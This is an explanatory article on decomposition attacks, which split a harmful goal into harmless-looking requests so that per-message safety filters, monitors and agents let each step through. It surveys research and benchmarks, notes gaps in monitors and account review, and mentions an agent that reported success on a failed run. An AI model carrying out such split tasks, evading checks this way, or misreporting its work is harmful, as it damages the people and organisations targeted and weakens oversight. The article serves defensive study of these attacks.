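# Decomposition attacks on AI agents and image generators

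## What is a decomposition attack, and what do safety filters look at?

In a decomposition attack, someone misuses an AI system by splitting a harmful goal into several requests that are each harmless on their own. The attacker sends the requests separately and combines the results. AI companies run safety filters on users' requests and the system's outputs, but a filter that judges one request at a time can let them all through.

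*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "decomposition attack" for attacks on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The attacker in the paper was a language model that turned a forbidden question into innocuous ones, put these to a larger model whose inputs and outputs were filtered, and assembled an answer from the replies. The concern now extends to agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a database or a mailbox, and to image generators that build up a picture over several requests.

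As a harmless example of how the attack works, suppose a newspaper puts a puzzle assistant on its website and instructs it never to reveal the day's answer, which is LANTERN. A filter blocks any reply that contains the word. One reader asks for the answer and gets a refusal. Another asks for the first letter, then the second, and so on to the seventh. No reply contains the word, so the filter passes all seven, and the reader has the answer. The newspaper could ban questions about letters, but then the assistant would also refuse readers who only want a hint.

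### The formal definition

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, put the definition in symbols. The user has a harmful goal h and splits it into a sequence of k requests, q₁ to qₖ, such that

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, while qᵢ ⊭ h for every single i.

The sign ⊨ means roughly "is enough to achieve". In the puzzle, h is learning the word and k is seven.

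Read strictly, this is a little weaker than the definition in words, because a request can fall short of h and still be harmful enough for a filter to catch. Pramod and colleagues allow for that by marking the agent's first harmful step separately from its commitment to h. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) sets a stricter standard for DecompBench, its collection of 253 harmful test tasks for agents. Each task must be harmful as a whole and need a sequence of dependent steps, and no subtask may be a harmful instruction in isolation. The whole task must also be too hard for a weak model without safety training, because otherwise an attacker could give it to that model and would have no reason to split it.

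Even in a test set designed to have harmless subtasks, not every subtask looks harmless on its own. Kothamasu and colleagues showed each subtask, without its neighbours or the parent task, to three guard models, which are separate models that developers train to label text as safe or unsafe. The guards labelled about 97% of the subtasks benign, and human labels on a sample of 150 agreed with the guards' labels 95% to 99% of the time. Tasks in this set have six subtasks on average, so if the remaining 3% were distributed independently, roughly one task in six would contain a subtask that a guard flags.

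A decomposition attack also differs from a jailbreak, which is usually understood as any attempt to make a model produce what its safety rules forbid. Glukhov and colleagues distinguish the two by how success is scored. A jailbreak scores 1 if the model's output falls in a set of forbidden outputs and 0 otherwise. The score for a decomposition attack is a matter of degree and measures how much more the attacker knows, or how much closer the attacker is to the goal, than before. For example, a reader who has L, A, N and T has nothing forbidden but can probably guess the rest.

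### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Say a user asks one to book a meeting room. The model reads the request and makes a tool call (an action outside the conversation) to query the office calendar. The calendar returns the free hours, and the software adds them to the conversation. The model reads everything so far and makes another call to reserve the room, then tells the user the meeting is set. The trace is the ordered record of all this. Pramod and colleagues write each entry in it as a triple of sender, receiver and content.

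An ordinary chatbot's output is the text of its reply, and a filter can read all of it. An agent's output is a change somewhere else, such as a new row in a database or a message in someone's inbox. Pramod and colleagues conclude that the attacker's message is never itself the harm, because only the agent's tool calls can cause it. Yet single tool calls tend to look harmless. Kothamasu and colleagues built their tasks from a catalogue of 335 actions, such as querying a database, posting a message or modifying a file, which are all neutral until someone fills in the details.

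Information can also pass between subtasks outside the conversation. In the DecompBench experiments, the researchers wiped the conversation after every subtask to imitate an attacker who uses a new account each time. The attack could still continue because each subtask could use files and records left by earlier ones. A filter that reads conversations would have found no link between the subtasks.

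A trace contains text from many sources, which allows a different kind of misuse called prompt injection. The harmful instruction sits in an email, a web page or some other tool result, and the agent follows it as though it came from the user, who is a bystander or the victim. In a decomposition attack, the user is the adversary, and the agent does what they ask.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, uses "direct" prompt injection to mean a user's attempt to override the instructions of the system or its developer, and "indirect" injection to mean malicious instructions in third-party content. Decomposition contrasts with the indirect kind. A developer can train a model to ignore instructions that arrive in a web page, and OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect injection in its internal tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with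 Astra. Such training does little against a split task, because every instruction comes from the person the agent is supposed to serve.

### How a chat-based image generator works

Someone asks a chatbot for a picture of a lighthouse, then asks for it at night, then wants a small boat in the foreground. Behind the chat window is a chain of components, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, write as

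I = F_out( M( Mem( F_in(Q) ) ) ).

The user sends a series of messages, Q. The input filter F_in checks each message, and the memory Mem stores those that pass. The system combines the stored messages into one description, from which the image model M generates an image. The output filter F_out checks this image before the user receives it as I.

The memory comes in three common forms. A buffer keeps the whole conversation and passes it on. With a summary, a language model condenses the conversation, which risks losing details. A retrieval memory stores past messages as lists of numbers that encode their meaning, and fetches those closest to the new request. The interfaces programmers use to send requests directly to an image model usually have no memory, so the model processes each request separately.

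In this chain, the image model works from a description that the user never typed in a single message, so an input filter that checks messages one at a time never checks the full description. However, the system combines the parts into one finished picture, and the output filter can examine all of it. Someone who splits a question for a chatbot instead combines the answers outside the system, where no filter operates. Zhao and colleagues therefore call the image version a multi-turn jailbreak, which fits because the system's final output is itself forbidden.

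Real products have more checks than the formula includes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a first policy check by a language model before a request reaches the image system. A safety model then examines all text and images that go into the image tool, as well as the finished picture. A check on the tool's input happens later than a check on the user's message, so it may well cover the combined description, though how much that helps depends on what the chatbot passes to the tool.

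### The layers of protection

Developers use several safeguards together because they assume that any single one will sometimes fail. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls this "defense in depth" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). For decomposition attacks, it is useful to know how much of the activity each safeguard covers.

Safety training, the layer inside the model, teaches it to decline harmful requests. The model can apply that training to everything in its current conversation, including tool results, but it can't see other conversations unless the surrounding software supplies information about them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests use fixed adversarial prompts, so they are poor evidence of how the model handles tasks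 that arrive in pieces. OpenAI's tests for self-harm and violence include a closer match to such tasks, conversations in which typically no single message reveals the intent. In these areas, OpenAI can also give the model a "safety context" that combines warning signs from several conversations.

The next layer consists of guard models, which filter inputs and outputs. The simplest ones check a single message or a single reply, which is less than any other layer examines. Recent ones take in more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic filter that evaluates each response in its full conversational context, because Anthropic's earlier system had weaknesses that came from examining outputs in isolation.

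Reading that much text for every user takes a lot of computing, so the companies do it in two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a lightweight detector screens all traffic using the model's internal activity and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This adds about 1% to the computing required. For biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, OpenAI similarly uses a fast classifier to decide whether a message touches one of those topics, then a slower reasoning model to decide whether to block the response. Two stages are a sensible way to save computing, but if part of a split task looks ordinary to the first stage, the second stage never checks it.

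Monitors over whole traces have a wider view. A monitor in this sense is a second system that reads the record of an agent's session and raises an alarm. OpenAI runs one on Astra that reviews the model's written reasoning along with its actions and the conversation, and can pause the session. It has a gap, however: some requests through the programmers' interface carry no lasting conversation identifier, and the monitor cannot join these into a complete trace. There is a further catch, which is that OpenAI built this monitor to find agents that stray outside their user's instructions. In a decomposition attack the agent stays well within them. A wide view is of limited use if the monitor is looking for something else. (Whether monitors aimed at misuse raise the alarm before the harm is done is a separate problem.)

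Account-level review considers the most activity but is the slowest to act. OpenAI can send an account that crosses certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer, and may restrict or ban it. Repeated borderline requests can count against an account even if each one was permissible. For accounts it rates as higher risk, OpenAI also makes the model refuse more often and gives its monitors more context. Businesses that build on its models can attach an identifier to each end user so that one user's behaviour does not count against the others.

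A review of one account cannot cover steps taken outside it. OpenAI's list of threats for Astra includes a user who combines individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". OpenAI cannot review the steps that such a user takes on another company's model.

### How researchers measure attacks and filters

Two of the standard measures describe the system under attack. The refusal rate is the share of tasks that a model explicitly declines, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful test tasks that someone gets it to complete. The two need not add up to 100%, because a model can attempt a task and fail. If an agent declines 60 of 100 harmful tasks, completes 10, and tries and fails at the other 30, its refusal rate is 60% and its attack success rate is 10%. A more capable agent that declined the same 60 tasks might complete 35, for an attack success rate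 of 35%.

Studies count successful attacks differently. Kothamasu and colleagues count a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint of a task, where a checkpoint is a concrete condition, such as a particular record being in a database. They count a split task as refused if the agent declines any part of it. OpenAI counts by prompt when testing its image system. It found that 1.09% of the prompts it wrote to provoke forbidden pictures got one past all the checks of the main Images 2.5 model. This per-prompt attack success rate can't be converted into a rate for pictures that a user builds up over ten requests.

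A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, so 20 flags on 1,000 harmless sessions make a rate of 2%. Because attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most alarms are false. If a service has 100,000 sessions a day and ten are attacks, a monitor that catches nine of them at a false-positive rate of 2% also raises about 2,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 220 is real. Pramod and colleagues report how many attacks their monitors catch while the false-positive rate stays under 10%. This is useful for comparing monitors, but at a rate of 10%, the same service would have about 10,000 false alarms a day.

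Companies sometimes accept high false-positive rates on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the filters to block many requests it knew were probably benign, as a safety margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the filters initially blocked almost all biology questions, and that a retrained filter later cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The opposite error, a false negative, is a harmful case that the filter misses. In a decomposition attack, each part is designed to be so ordinary that it is debatable whether letting it through counts as a false negative.

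Most detectors give a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold that someone has to choose. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures a detector without fixing that threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful sessions score 9 and 6, and three harmless ones score 7, 4 and 2. The harmful session scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

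Pramod and colleagues found that monitors that judge the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks and 0.99 on prompt injection. Monitors that judge the content of the conversation reached 0.52 on prompt injection, barely better than chance. The 0.95 is a good score for telling attacks from harmless sessions once the whole trace is available, but an alarm after the last tool call counts as much toward that score as one before it.

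## Why can a filter approve every part of a harmful whole?

A filter that checks one message at a time can miss harm because the harmful content is disguised or because the message contains nothing harmful. A better filter can help with disguised content, but it can't help against a decomposition attack if it still judges each message alone.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, worked on both problems a year before *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* gave decomposition attacks their name. They model a filter as a rule with a set P of permissible texts. The filter passes a text unchanged if it is in P, and otherwise replaces it with a permissible text such as a refusal. A company can define P by form ("no reply contains the word LANTERN") or by meaning ("no reply gives away the answer"). Form is easy to check, but filtering dangerous content usually requires a definition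 based on meaning.

### Disguised content

Meaning is especially hard to check when the text is a computer program. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general procedure can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. Some programs are harmful and others aren't, so no filter can judge all programs correctly. Real computers have limited memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper, also concedes that attackers may have no reliable way to find the undecidable cases.

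The 2023 paper's main theorem does apply to texts of limited length. It rests on two assumptions:

- The model can encode its answer by any reversible rule g that the user gives it.
- A forbidden text stays forbidden in encoded form if the recipient can decode it.

In the puzzle assistant example, a reader could ask for the answer with each letter moved one place along the alphabet and get MBOUFSO. The reply gives the word away without containing it. The filter reads only the reply and has no record of the rule. For any reply, there is some rule that turns a forbidden text into it, so the filter can never rule out that the reply is a forbidden text in code. If any text is forbidden, the filter would therefore have to block every reply under the second assumption. The set of permissible replies, P, is then either empty or contains every text up to length n, which is written P ∈ {∅, Σⁿ}, where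 ∅ is the empty set and Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to that length.

This standard is very strict. It forbids a reply merely because someone might be able to decode it into something bad, which would stop the newspaper from publishing even a weather forecast. The theorem also assumes a filter with unusually little information. In practice, the user normally has to tell the model which code to use, and a filter that reads the request together with the reply can look for that instruction. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover such filters, which companies now use.

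The theorem left open whether filtering the input could work instead. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) answered part of that question using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to open. If a user locks a request inside one, a large model has time to open it, but a much faster filter does not. Assuming such puzzles exist, Ball and colleagues prove that for some models no substantially faster filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. They prove a similar result for outputs. They acknowledge that the models in the proofs are contrived. The time-lock result for inputs also no longer holds if the filter has as much computing time as the model.

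### Harmless pieces

Another argument in the 2023 paper needs no disguise. Glukhov and colleagues call the attack "Mosaic Prompts" and write the harmful text as

w = S({e₁, e₂, …, eₙ}).

Each eᵢ is a permissible piece, and S is the structure that fits the pieces together. The user asks for the pieces in separate conversations and supplies S. In the puzzle, w is LANTERN, the pieces are its letters, and S is their order. Even a filter that interpreted every reply perfectly would pass the letter N, because the letter is harmless on its own and the filter has no access to the other letters or their order.

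The same letter could go to an honest reader who only wants a hint. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat this ambiguity as central to the problem and conclude that "better classification of the current request alone cannot resolve it". For their experiments, they broke 91 forbidden tasks into 365 pieces of functionality and assembled 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces, about 31 for each.

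Restricting a model's replies does little to stop it from leaking information. If an output filter allows only "yes" and "no", a user can still find a word by asking whether it is in the first half of the dictionary, then in which half of that half, and so on. Twenty replies are enough to pick one word out of a million. With enough questions, a user can extract any text through a filter that allows two different replies, unless an input filter blocks the questions.

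Glukhov and colleagues call defence against mosaic prompts "in most cases futile", a stronger claim than their argument supports. They show that the attack is possible but not how often it is worthwhile. The attacker has to know the structure S and which pieces to ask for, and in a difficult field that may be most of the expertise required. A company could approve a fixed list of replies in advance and check every combination, but this quickly becomes impractical because 1,000 approved replies can form about eight trillion sets of five.

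### Measuring the leak

If no single answer is forbidden, a measure of success has to add up what the attacker learns from all of them. Glukhov and colleagues provide one in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. Call the forbidden question q and its correct answer a\*. Before the attack, the attacker gives a\* the probability p(a\*|q). Afterwards, with a record h of all the exchanges, the attacker gives it p(a\*|h,q). The harmful information leaked is

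L = p(a\*|h,q) × log [ p(a\*|h,q) / p(a\*|q) ].

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become, and the factor in front multiplies this by the final confidence. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, so they would count equally without that factor. With it, the leaks are 0.02 and 1.98 respectively (using natural logarithms).

Suppose a reader of the puzzle page starts with 1,000 equally likely words, and any one letter narrows them to 40. That letter leaks 0.08. If the first three letters leave only two words, together they leak 3.1, and all seven letters leak 6.9. If seven readers each got one letter, the leaks would total 0.56, so most of the 6.9 comes from one person having all the letters.

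In the paper's experiment, a small language model attacked a larger one, Llama 3.1 70B, which had filters on its inputs and outputs. The researchers used 35 biology and 64 chemistry multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, all of which the filter flagged as unsafe when it saw them directly. They measured how much information each attack leaked, on a scale where going from an even guess among four options to certainty would score 1.39. On biology, decomposition scored 0.95 on average with one attacking model and 0.59 with another, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for PAIR, an automated jailbreak method. Decomposition also leaked more on chemistry, and three of the four differences were statistically significant.

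Decomposition also triggered the filters less often. With the first attacking model, in attacks of about six exchanges, the filters raised 0.34 flags per biology attack for decomposition and 1.15 for PAIR. These results are for 2024 models, and picking the right option on a test is far from being able to do something dangerous.

A more capable model should give better pieces. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, use the harmless example of someone who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, then builds a robot from the answers. They prove that

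|R(n) − R\*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

R(n) is the probability that k answers from a model of size n combine into something forbidden. R\* is the same probability for the ideal answers the model is trained to imitate, and Δ is the average distance between the model's answers and those ideal ones. As the model gets better at ordinary questions, Δ shrinks and R(n) must approach R\*. This doesn't necessarily raise the risk, because R\* may be tiny.

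The bound is also loose. For five questions, it rules nothing out once Δ reaches 0.4, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. In an answer of 200 tokens (the word fragments that models produce), an average error of 0.002 per token is enough to bring Δ to 0.4.

The experiment by Liao and colleagues is better evidence. They took 600 harmful goals, split each into five neutral questions and varied only the model that answered. A panel of four language models judged that larger models within the Qwen and Gemma families could give answers that were more useful for the harmful goal once combined. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% of the questions outright and partly refused another 19.2%. Partial refusals could still leave useful fragments, as one would expect if leakage is a matter of degree.

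### What a guarantee costs

To promise safety, a company would have to limit the leak over all the answers together. Glukhov and colleagues state the condition as

sup I(p; q₁, …, qₖ) ≤ ε.

I is the expected leak, meaning the average of L over the filtered model's possible replies, summed over all forbidden answers if there are several. The q's are the attacker's k questions, p is the attacker's starting belief, and ε is the most leakage the company will tolerate. "Sup" (supremum) means the worst case over every set of k questions and every starting belief the company wants to guard against.

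Nobody can check every set of questions, so the paper derives a limit on the total from a limit on each answer. If no single answer has an expected leak above ε, the total for k answers is at most

kε + D.

D measures how much the answers depend on one another in ways the secret doesn't explain. It is zero if, for example, the secret fully determines every answer. When D is zero, a company that wants to keep the total for ten answers below 0.1 would have to hold each answer to 0.01. The calculation assumes the filter has no memory of a user's earlier requests, so it doesn't apply to stateful defences.

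The theorem bounds only the expected leak, so it gives a company with a particular secret less protection than the formula suggests. The proof treats the attacker's beliefs and the model's answers as one consistent probability distribution, so the average runs over the replies that the attacker would expect. A reader with 1,000 candidate words thinks there is only a 4% chance that the first letter is L. The expected leak about LANTERN is therefore about 0.003 per letter, or 0.02 for seven, and the expected leak from all seven together is 0.007, so the bound holds. But when the answer really is LANTERN, the seven letters together leak 6.9, about twelve times the sum of their separate leaks.

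The paper also describes a filter that meets the condition, by returning the model's real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where

t = min( ε / I₁, 1 )

and I₁ is the worst expected leak from one unfiltered answer. If I₁ is 0.5 and the limit per answer is 0.01, then t is 0.02, and users get an empty reply 98% of the time. An empty reply is useless, so the filtered model keeps exactly the fraction t of its usefulness, in this case 2%. The company could apply the filter only to questions that bear on a forbidden topic, but then it has to work out which ones those are, and that was the problem to begin with.

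No company is likely to run a filter that discards answers at random. The last theorem is more general and covers any filter that meets the condition. For an honest user who wants to learn something, it gives

information gained ≤ ε + inf ( H + I′ ).

H measures how uncertain someone with the attacker's knowledge would still be about the user's question, and I′ measures what the reply reveals about permitted conclusions. "Inf" (infimum) means the smallest value over all the forbidden questions and attackers. A question about tides has a large H, because knowing about weapons doesn't answer it, so the limit hardly matters. A toxicologist whose question is nearly the same as a forbidden one may learn little more than ε. The trade-off is therefore worst for experts in the fields that the filters are meant to guard. Anthropic's first filters for Fable 5, which blocked almost all biology questions,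 had this kind of drawback.

### From answers to actions and images

The mosaic argument applies to agents almost unchanged, because the pieces can be tool calls. Glukhov and colleagues cite a precedent in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where several robots together poison a human by each taking a step that looks innocent.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal version. One agent has capability u₁, another has u₂, and reaching a forbidden goal f takes both. Neither agent can reach f alone, so a check of each one passes, but together they can. Spera says openly that the mathematics is not new. The paper adds a count of 900 records of ordinary tasks with several tools, of which 42.6% contained a step that needed several inputs at once, as when a travel agent needs a customer's profile, flight results and hotel results to find the best price. This shows that joint dependencies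 are common, not that 42.6% of tasks are dangerous. (Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method.)

The number of sequences an agent can carry out grows quickly as it gains capabilities. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) treats an agent's "skill" as a set of capabilities that the agent can use in any order, and proves that every part of a safe combination of skills is safe, but that safe skills can form an unsafe combination. By its definition, a skill with two capabilities allows four sequences. Two such skills with no overlap allow 64 when combined, and a reviewer who checked each skill separately would have seen only eight of them. Spera's algorithm can quickly work out everything that a set of capabilities can reach if someone has written down all the rules for what enables what, but a real office system doesn't come with such a list.

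The leakage measure is poorly suited to actions because it measures what the attacker believes. Someone who gets an agent to delete a company's records may have learned nothing, in which case L is zero even though the harm is complete. A more natural measure for actions is how close the system is to the harmful end state. Each step in the DecompBench tasks changes the state only partly, but Kothamasu and colleagues do not derive a limit like kε for such changes.

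Another difference may favour the defender. Actions combine in a database or mailbox that its owner can inspect, rather than in the attacker's notes, where answers are combined. The 2023 version of the mosaic paper suggests that a tool such as an email interface may be able to assemble permitted outputs into harmful behaviour, but the 2024 version says that it may not. The DecompBench experiments support the 2023 version, since their subtasks build on files and records that previous subtasks left behind.

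For images, whether the mosaic argument applies depends on where the parts are combined. It doesn't apply when a chat-based generator builds up one picture, because the output filter can examine the finished whole. It does apply if someone requests the lighthouse and the boat as separate pictures and combines them in an editor. Glukhov and colleagues mention images only in passing, noting that acceptable outputs can be composed into deepfakes. Their leakage measure also fits images poorly, because a forged photograph does harm through its effect on the people who see it, regardless of what its maker has learned.

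### Where the evidence of harm lies

Jailbreaks and decomposition attacks leave their evidence in different places.

| Type of misuse | Where the evidence is | What a filter has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt jailbreak | In one disguised message and the forbidden reply to it | One exchange |
| Multi-turn jailbreak | In a conversation that ends in a forbidden reply | The final reply, and often the messages before it |
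| Decomposition attack | Only in the combination | All the parts and how they fit together |

Decomposition attacks are easy to confuse with other jailbreaks. Some single-prompt jailbreaks cut a forbidden word into fragments and ask the model to put it back together. This splits the wording of one request, but the reply is still forbidden, so an output filter could catch it. A conversation that starts innocently and escalates by small steps also leads to a forbidden reply that a filter could catch.

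In May 2026, Cisco, a network equipment and security company, published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Across the models, attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn attacks. Between single prompts and multi-turn attacks, the rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro.

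More turns did not always help the attacker. Attacks on all three Amazon Nova models succeeded less often in conversation, with the rate for Nova Micro falling from 64.9% to 30.9%. A single setting could also matter more than the choice of model. Turning on reasoning mode lowered the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5% in the multi-turn test. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters a finished product would have and chose difficult prompts, so the rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in real use. All 15 models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.

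The figures show that a model's record on single prompts is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks in a conversation. They do not measure decomposition. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026), the attacks used five families of strategy, and only one, "information decomposition and reassembly", involves splitting a request. Cisco's average success rates by family run from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play, so the rate for splitting is within that range. That rate would cover only splitting within one conversation, where the model has access to all the earlier messages.

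The gap between the two ranges also doesn't cleanly measure what extra turns add, because the single prompts and the conversations used different methods of attack. The scoring is a bigger obstacle. Cisco counted an attack as successful when a response within the conversation met the attacker's objective. If someone had collected seven harmless replies and combined them outside the conversation, Cisco would have recorded seven failures.

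## How often do agents carry out a split task that they would refuse whole?

Cisco scored what happened inside each conversation, so its test could not detect harm that someone assembles afterwards. This is easier to measure with agents, because the parts of a split task come together in a database or shared folder that a researcher can check after the last subtask. Kothamasu and colleagues did this with the 253 harmful tasks of DecompBench. Six of the seven agents they tested each refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole. When given the same tasks in pieces, those six each refused between 5.5% and 16.6% and fully completed between 42.7% and 68.3%.

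### How DecompBench works

Most earlier collections of harmful tasks for agents consist of single instructions. Many don't split cleanly, because a part may still reveal the purpose or the steps may be ones that no real attacker would take. Kothamasu and colleagues therefore started from the steps. They wrote 101 templates by hand, each a graph that shows which abstract steps a task needs and which steps depend on the results of others. Software filled in each step with a suitable action from the catalogue of 335, and a language model rejected combinations that would be implausible in real life. Another model, GPT-4o, turned the remaining graphs into instructions that state the goal but not the procedure. The researchers then checked the finished tasks themselves.

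The graphs meet one of the four criteria for a valid task, that it has dependent steps. Guard models judged about 97% of the 1,522 subtasks benign, which is evidence that the parts are harmless. Agents' reactions show that the whole tasks are plainly harmful. GPT-5-mini refused 88% of them, but only 24% of 99 malicious tasks from an older collection, OpenAgentSafety.

To test whether the tasks are too hard for a weak model without safety training, the researchers gave them whole to a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, altered so that it no longer refuses. It didn't refuse any of the tasks, but it completed none and met only about 6% of their conditions. An attacker with only that model would have a reason to want a stronger one. But the test doesn't show how the weak model would do if an attacker gave it the subtasks instead.

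The agents worked in a simulated office. It ran real software, including GitLab for code, PostgreSQL for databases, OwnCloud for files and RocketChat for messages, but the data were invented. In the first version of the benchmark, which had 250 tasks, a task used 2.64 services on average and up to seven. About 11% of the tasks also required the agent to message a simulated colleague. The tasks fall into eight categories:

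- data theft
- destruction of systems or data
- tampering with audit records
- harassment of individuals
- unauthorised access
- financial crime
- deception of staff
- attacks on a company's software supply

Each agent attempted every task in two ways. In one, it received the whole task in a single message. In the other, GPT-4o had divided the task into three to nine subtasks, which the researchers sent one at a time. They wiped the conversation after each subtask, so only the changes to the office's files and databases carried over. They reset the office before each new task.

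The evaluation measured success by the state of the office, not by what the agent said about its own work. Some checkpoints used fixed rules, such as whether a certain file was in a certain folder. A language model judged conditions that no rule could capture, such as whether a document was convincing. In one failed run, the agent completed the early steps, but then misread a reply and passed the wrong value on to every later step. It reported success throughout, but the evaluation found none of the required changes.

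### What the agents did

The figures for GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder are averages of three runs. The other agents had one run each.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
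| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The design makes a fall in refusals likely, because an agent that receives a harmless request with no history has little reason to decline it. Declining would also be wrong if an ordinary employee had sent the request. The completion rates are more informative because they show that the subtasks together produce the harmful result, even when the only link between them is what earlier subtasks left in the office's systems.

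The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused split tasks two to three times as often as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They may be better at noticing a suspicious pattern, or they may be catching the tasks that GPT-4o split badly. Roughly one task in six probably contains a subtask that a guard model would flag, which is close to the 14.6% and 16.6% that the two newest models refused. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the refusals with the flags task by task.

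Refusals account for between 12% and 32% of the split tasks that the first six agents in the table failed to complete. In the rest, the agent attempted the task but made a mistake. Misuse of a service, such as a malformed command, was the most common cause for four of the seven agents, but no single cause explains more than 30% of any agent's execution failures.

Many of these failed attempts got far. GPT-5-mini completed 68.3% of the split tasks but passed 87.4% of all checkpoints, and in 57% of its execution failures the first error came in the last third of the sequence. A real attacker who completed five of six steps could already have done damage, so the completion rate probably understates the harm. The checkpoint figures slightly overstate progress, however. Claude Opus 5 refused 96.4% of whole tasks and completed none, yet passed 13.7% of their checkpoints. Either it took some steps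 before refusing, or some checkpoint conditions were already met at the start.

Claude Opus 5 is a much stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5, but it completed 25 percentage points fewer split tasks. Refusals account for only eight of those points, and the other 17 come from tasks that it attempted without success. The scoring may explain this, because it treats every failure without an explicit refusal as a lack of capability. An agent that did a safer version of the task without saying so would count as incapable. So would one that did the harmful step but labelled it honestly, since Kothamasu and colleagues list failures in which the wording or metadata reveals the intent. If agents often did either, the newer models are somewhat safer than their refusal rates suggest.

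Unlike the other six agents, Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model, refused only 23.9% of the whole tasks. It completed 15.7% of them, so an attacker would not need to split those tasks or use a better-guarded model. Splitting still doubled its success rate to 32.0%, only partly because it refused less often. It completed about a third of the split tasks, compared with about a fifth of the whole tasks it did not refuse. A split task comes with a plan, which helps even an agent that was willing to do the whole task. The plan presumably also raised the other six agents' success rates, but they attempted too few whole tasks to tell by how much.

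### Why tool use spreads out the evidence of harm

Suppose an office forbids anyone to book its only large meeting room for a whole week, but an employee wants to do so. The employee asks the agent to reserve the room on Monday for a training day, then uses four new conversations to reserve the other days, one at a time, for other purposes. No single message or tool call breaks the rule, but the five bookings together do.

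When an agent reserves a room, adds a row to a database or uploads a file, whether the call does harm depends on facts that the call doesn't contain. For example, the call that reserves a room for a training day is the same whether the training day is real or invented. A chatbot's forbidden answers, by contrast, usually differ from permitted ones in their wording, and a guard model can learn the difference.

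*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks in which a language model played a malicious user and adjusted its messages to the agent's replies. In one, it tried to persuade the agent to carry out a harmful task. In the other, it led the agent through a series of tool calls that were each harmless on their own. Claude 4.5 gave in to persuasion in 27.2% of cases but carried out the series of calls in 73.3%. The rates were 59.8% and 94.6% for GPT-5.1, and 46.2% and 95.9% for Gemini 3. All six agents in the study did worse against the series of calls. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, because the attacker had up to 20 turns for the series of calls and only seven for persuasion. Even so, the 46-point gap for Claude 4.5 fits the idea that safety training mostly teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, which a series of neutral calls doesn't contain.

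The harm is also harder to stop in time because it lies in a changed state of the world. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out that a filter can often catch harmful text before it reaches anyone, whereas an agent's action may be difficult to reverse. When they collected sessions to train a defence, they had to discard those in which the harm was done before the final request, because controlling the agent's next action could no longer prevent it. In the meeting room example, a check that runs after the fifth reservation comes too late for a colleague who needed the room on Monday.

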